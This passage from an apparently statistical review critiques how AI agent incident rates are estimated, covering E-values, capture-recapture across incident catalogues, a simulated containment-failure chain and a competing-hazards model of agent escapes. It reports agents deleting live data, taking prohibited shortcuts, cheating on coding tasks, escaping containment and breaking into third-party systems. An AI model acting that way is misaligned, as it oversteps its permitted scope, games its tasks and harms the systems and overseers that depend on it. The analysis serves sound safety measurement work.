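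Comparisons over time need a further assumption, that the reporting rate stayed the same. Suppose the developer adds a safeguard and reports of deletions fall from six to three over the next million runs. If the reporting rate could be anywhere from 1% to 10% in each period, there were between 60 and 600 deletions before the change and between 30 and 300 after it. The safeguard could have prevented 95% of deletions, or deletions could have become five times as common. If the reporting rate did stay the same, the counts suggest a 50% reduction, but a drop of three reports could easily be due to chance.

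### The E-value

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend Manski's bounds for incident databases, together with a measure called the E-value. The E-value shows how strong an unmeasured difference between two groups would have to be to explain away an observed risk ratio RR:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For risk ratios (RR) below 1, researchers use 1/RR in the formula. Suppose production logs show that an agent deletes data in 2% of runs without an approval step and in 1% of runs with one. The RR is 2, so the E-value is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole difference if it were 3.4 times as common in the runs without approval and made a deletion 3.4 times as likely.

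The factor can explain the difference without reaching this value on both counts, although Srivastava and Sah write that it must. If it makes deletion ten times as likely, it needs to be only 2.25 times as common in the runs without approval. An agent cannot delete live data without access to it, so access would explain the difference if it were twice as common in those runs. An E-value of 3.4 is therefore less reassuring than it seems for this kind of failure.

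The E-value also does not account for selective reporting. If people were twice as likely to report a deletion when there had been no approval step, the reports would show a risk ratio of 2 even if the approval step had no effect. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) gives a medical example of unequal reporting. Recorded rates of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, were 0.57 per 100,000 among military personnel deployed to the 1991 Gulf War and 0.38 among others, a ratio of 1.5. After the researchers adjusted for missing cases, the rates were 0.76 and 0.44, a ratio of 1.7.

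### A formula for automation risk

Srivastava and Sah's main proposal is a formula for the expected loss from an automated decision:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. The formula is valid if harm requires a failure and the automation level does not affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the second condition may not hold.

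One worked example uses an invented credit system that fails in 3% of decisions, with an average loss of $50,000 when a failure causes harm. The expected loss is correctly given as $1,275 per decision if 85% of failures cause harm, and $225 if human reviewers reduce that share to 15%.

However, their formula doesn't support their advice to shift money from preventing failures to controlling their effects when failures are very likely to cause harm. In the formula, a high P(H | F, A) increases the benefit of preventing failures. In the credit example, lowering the failure rate by one percentage point saves $425 per decision, while lowering the chance that a failure causes harm by one point saves $15. The better investment also depends on what each reduction costs, and cutting a 3% failure rate by one point may be expensive.

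The paper repeats the mistake of dividing failures by failures when it analyzes a real incident. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software deployment. Srivastava and Sah set this loss equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million and conclude that P(F) was about 98% per deployment. But $440 million is what the firm lost on one day, not its average loss over all deployments. If P(F) had been 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would have been $450,000, and the same disaster could still have happened. They also use 0.9, their score for the level of automation, as though it were the probability of harm. Estimating P(F) would require the number of deployments that went well, and Srivastava and Sah list such denominators among the data that future studies need.

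### Estimating missing incidents from overlapping lists

Capture–recapture can estimate how many incidents two catalogues both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

Suppose one catalogue has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 30 appear in both. The first catalogue contains 30 of the second's 80 incidents, or 37.5%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is

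N = (120 × 80) / 30 = 320

The two catalogues contain 170 different incidents, and about 150 more are missing from both, which makes a total of about 320. The 95% interval for that total is roughly 240 to 390, accounting only for chance.

The method assumes that an incident's presence in one catalogue does not affect its chance of being in the other. Press coverage breaks this assumption. Suppose there were 800 incidents, newspapers covered 320 of them, and both catalogues drew only on newspapers. The overlap would still be about 30, and the formula would still give 320, the number that newspapers covered. If the catalogues had drawn independently on all 800, they would have shared only about 12.

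Two of the best-known catalogues probably have this problem. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, and they think the two draw on substantially overlapping sources. If every incident in the smaller catalogue were also in the larger one, capture–recapture would give an estimated total of 9,218, which would mean that the OECD's monitor had missed no incidents.

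Differences in severity have a similar effect, even when the lists come from different sources. Suppose each list includes 60% of 100 severe incidents and 5% of 900 mild ones. Each list would have 105 incidents, with about 38 in common, and the estimate would be 288 instead of 1,000. Analysing severe and mild incidents separately would remove this bias, but only about two mild incidents would appear on both lists, too few for a stable estimate.

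Failing to recognise that two entries describe the same incident raises the estimate. If an editor overlooked 10 of the 30 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 320 to 480. Matching AI incidents is difficult in practice because both catalogues sometimes combine several related events in one entry.

A better second list would come from a source with little connection to the press. Companies' filings with the US securities regulator are one possible source. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares them with 1,901 AI incidents, but it matches them by type of risk, so a match does not show that a filing described the incident. Its sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. A company could instead compare its own server alerts with its customers' complaints, although a large deletion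 is likely to trigger both.

With more than two lists, researchers can model some of the dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) records which of several systems reported each incident and how many people died, then estimates the unreported incidents and deaths separately for each period or region. Such estimates depend on the model used. In the Gulf War study, six models gave estimates of 40 to 53 ALS cases among deployed personnel.

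### A simulation of the Hugging Face attack

A precise result can come entirely from assumptions. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, simulated attacks like the one on Hugging Face as a chain of five events: an agent takes a prohibited shortcut, escapes containment, gains usable access, keeps it, and avoids detection. They ran the simulation 100,000 times for each of four security arrangements:

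| Security arrangement | Simulated runs with an incident | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | 2.498% | 2.401–2.595% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.868% | 1.784–1.952% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.093% | 1.029–1.157% |
| Strong controls of every kind | 0.301% | 0.267–0.335% |

The intervals cover only the simulation's random error, so Ozer and colleagues could make them as narrow as they liked by running it longer. They took the five stages from the incident, but it supplied no probabilities. With weak controls and average inputs, their equations give the stages chances of about 36%, 53%, 46%, 32% and 75%, which multiply to 2.1%. Halving each chance would reduce the product to 0.07%. The researchers say they cannot validate the absolute rates because no real-world frequency exists for this kind of event.

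They place more weight on the ranking of the arrangements. They changed every coefficient in the model by up to 25% in either direction, 300 times, and strong controls of every kind always ranked first. But the equations guarantee this result, because every control lowers the chance of at least one stage and changes of up to 25% cannot reverse that. The finding that an agent's capability matters most also depends heavily on the model's design, because capability appears in four of the five equations and no other input appears in more than two.

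The simulation is more useful as a list of what to measure. Testers could use a controlled environment to estimate the chance of each stage, but multiplying those estimates would still be risky because, as Ozer and colleagues note, a single misconfiguration could weaken isolation, credentials and monitoring at once. Their model largely ignores this possibility.

### A common model for incidents and benchmarks

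In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) tries to describe incident reports and test results in the same terms. In his model, an agent makes repeated attempts until it completes the task as approved, stops safely, does something outside its permitted scope (an "escape"), or runs out of attempts. Each ending has a "hazard" in the statistical sense, which is the chance that it happens at a given step if it has not happened already.

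If these chances stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

(e / T) × [1 − (1 − T)^K]

where e is the chance of an escape per attempt and T is the combined chance of all three endings. Suppose a task has no permitted solution and e is 1%. An agent that never stops has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 attempts. If it also has a 4% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, the figure falls to 20%. A test that records only escapes cannot show whether a low rate comes from an agent that rarely misbehaves or one that gives up early.

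Bouke also splits e into a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. In one test he cites, agents tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. The harm rate was only 12%, but these agents could be dangerous in a less secure environment.

Neither a nor b can be estimated from incident reports. In 20 of the 22 incidents Bouke reviewed, the environment had let an out-of-scope action succeed. He takes this as a sign that escapes often combine a persistent agent with a permissive environment. But 20 out of 22 is not an estimate of b, because successful actions are much more likely than blocked ones to become incidents. Bouke says that the reports do not give the number of blocked attempts.

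His most striking figure is a ratio of 47. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The ratio is therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Never-solved tasks were about 47 times as likely as other tasks to come up on the board, or between 44 and 51 times allowing for rounding of the 93%. This assumes that OpenAI's two figures cover the same 898 tasks. The ratio is per task, and agents may have made many more attempts at the tasks they could not solve. If they made ten times as many per task, the ratio per attempt would be about 4.7.

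Bouke separates what published figures establish from what his model merely suggests:

| Published result | What it establishes | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Never-solved tasks dominated the message board | Agents discussed them far more often per task | That each attempt at such a task was also riskier |
| GPT-5 cheated on 9% of contradictory coding tasks instead of 54% when it could ask for human help | The option reduced cheating | That it worked only by making the model stop more often |
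| OpenAI's report says its models "rarely 'gave up'" | OpenAI's description of the runs | That the chance of a safe stop was close to zero |

Even a correct estimate of one agent's escape rate may not apply to a group. If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of escaping and act independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 63%. If their behaviour is linked, that chance could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case were exchanging messages, so a calculation that assumes independence would be unreliable.

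Most tests do not record enough to estimate the model's quantities. Of the 102 agent evaluations in Bouke's review, 79 did not distinguish running out of attempts from failing, and none published everything the full model requires. Incident reports were also hard to classify. Two readers agreed in only 55% of the incidents on whether the agent's task had a permitted solution. They disagreed mostly because one inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown".

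A recorded outcome can also misrepresent what the agent tried to do. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times and later broke into third-party systems. This agent's safe-stop rate would be zero if it were calculated from a log that recorded only completed stops.
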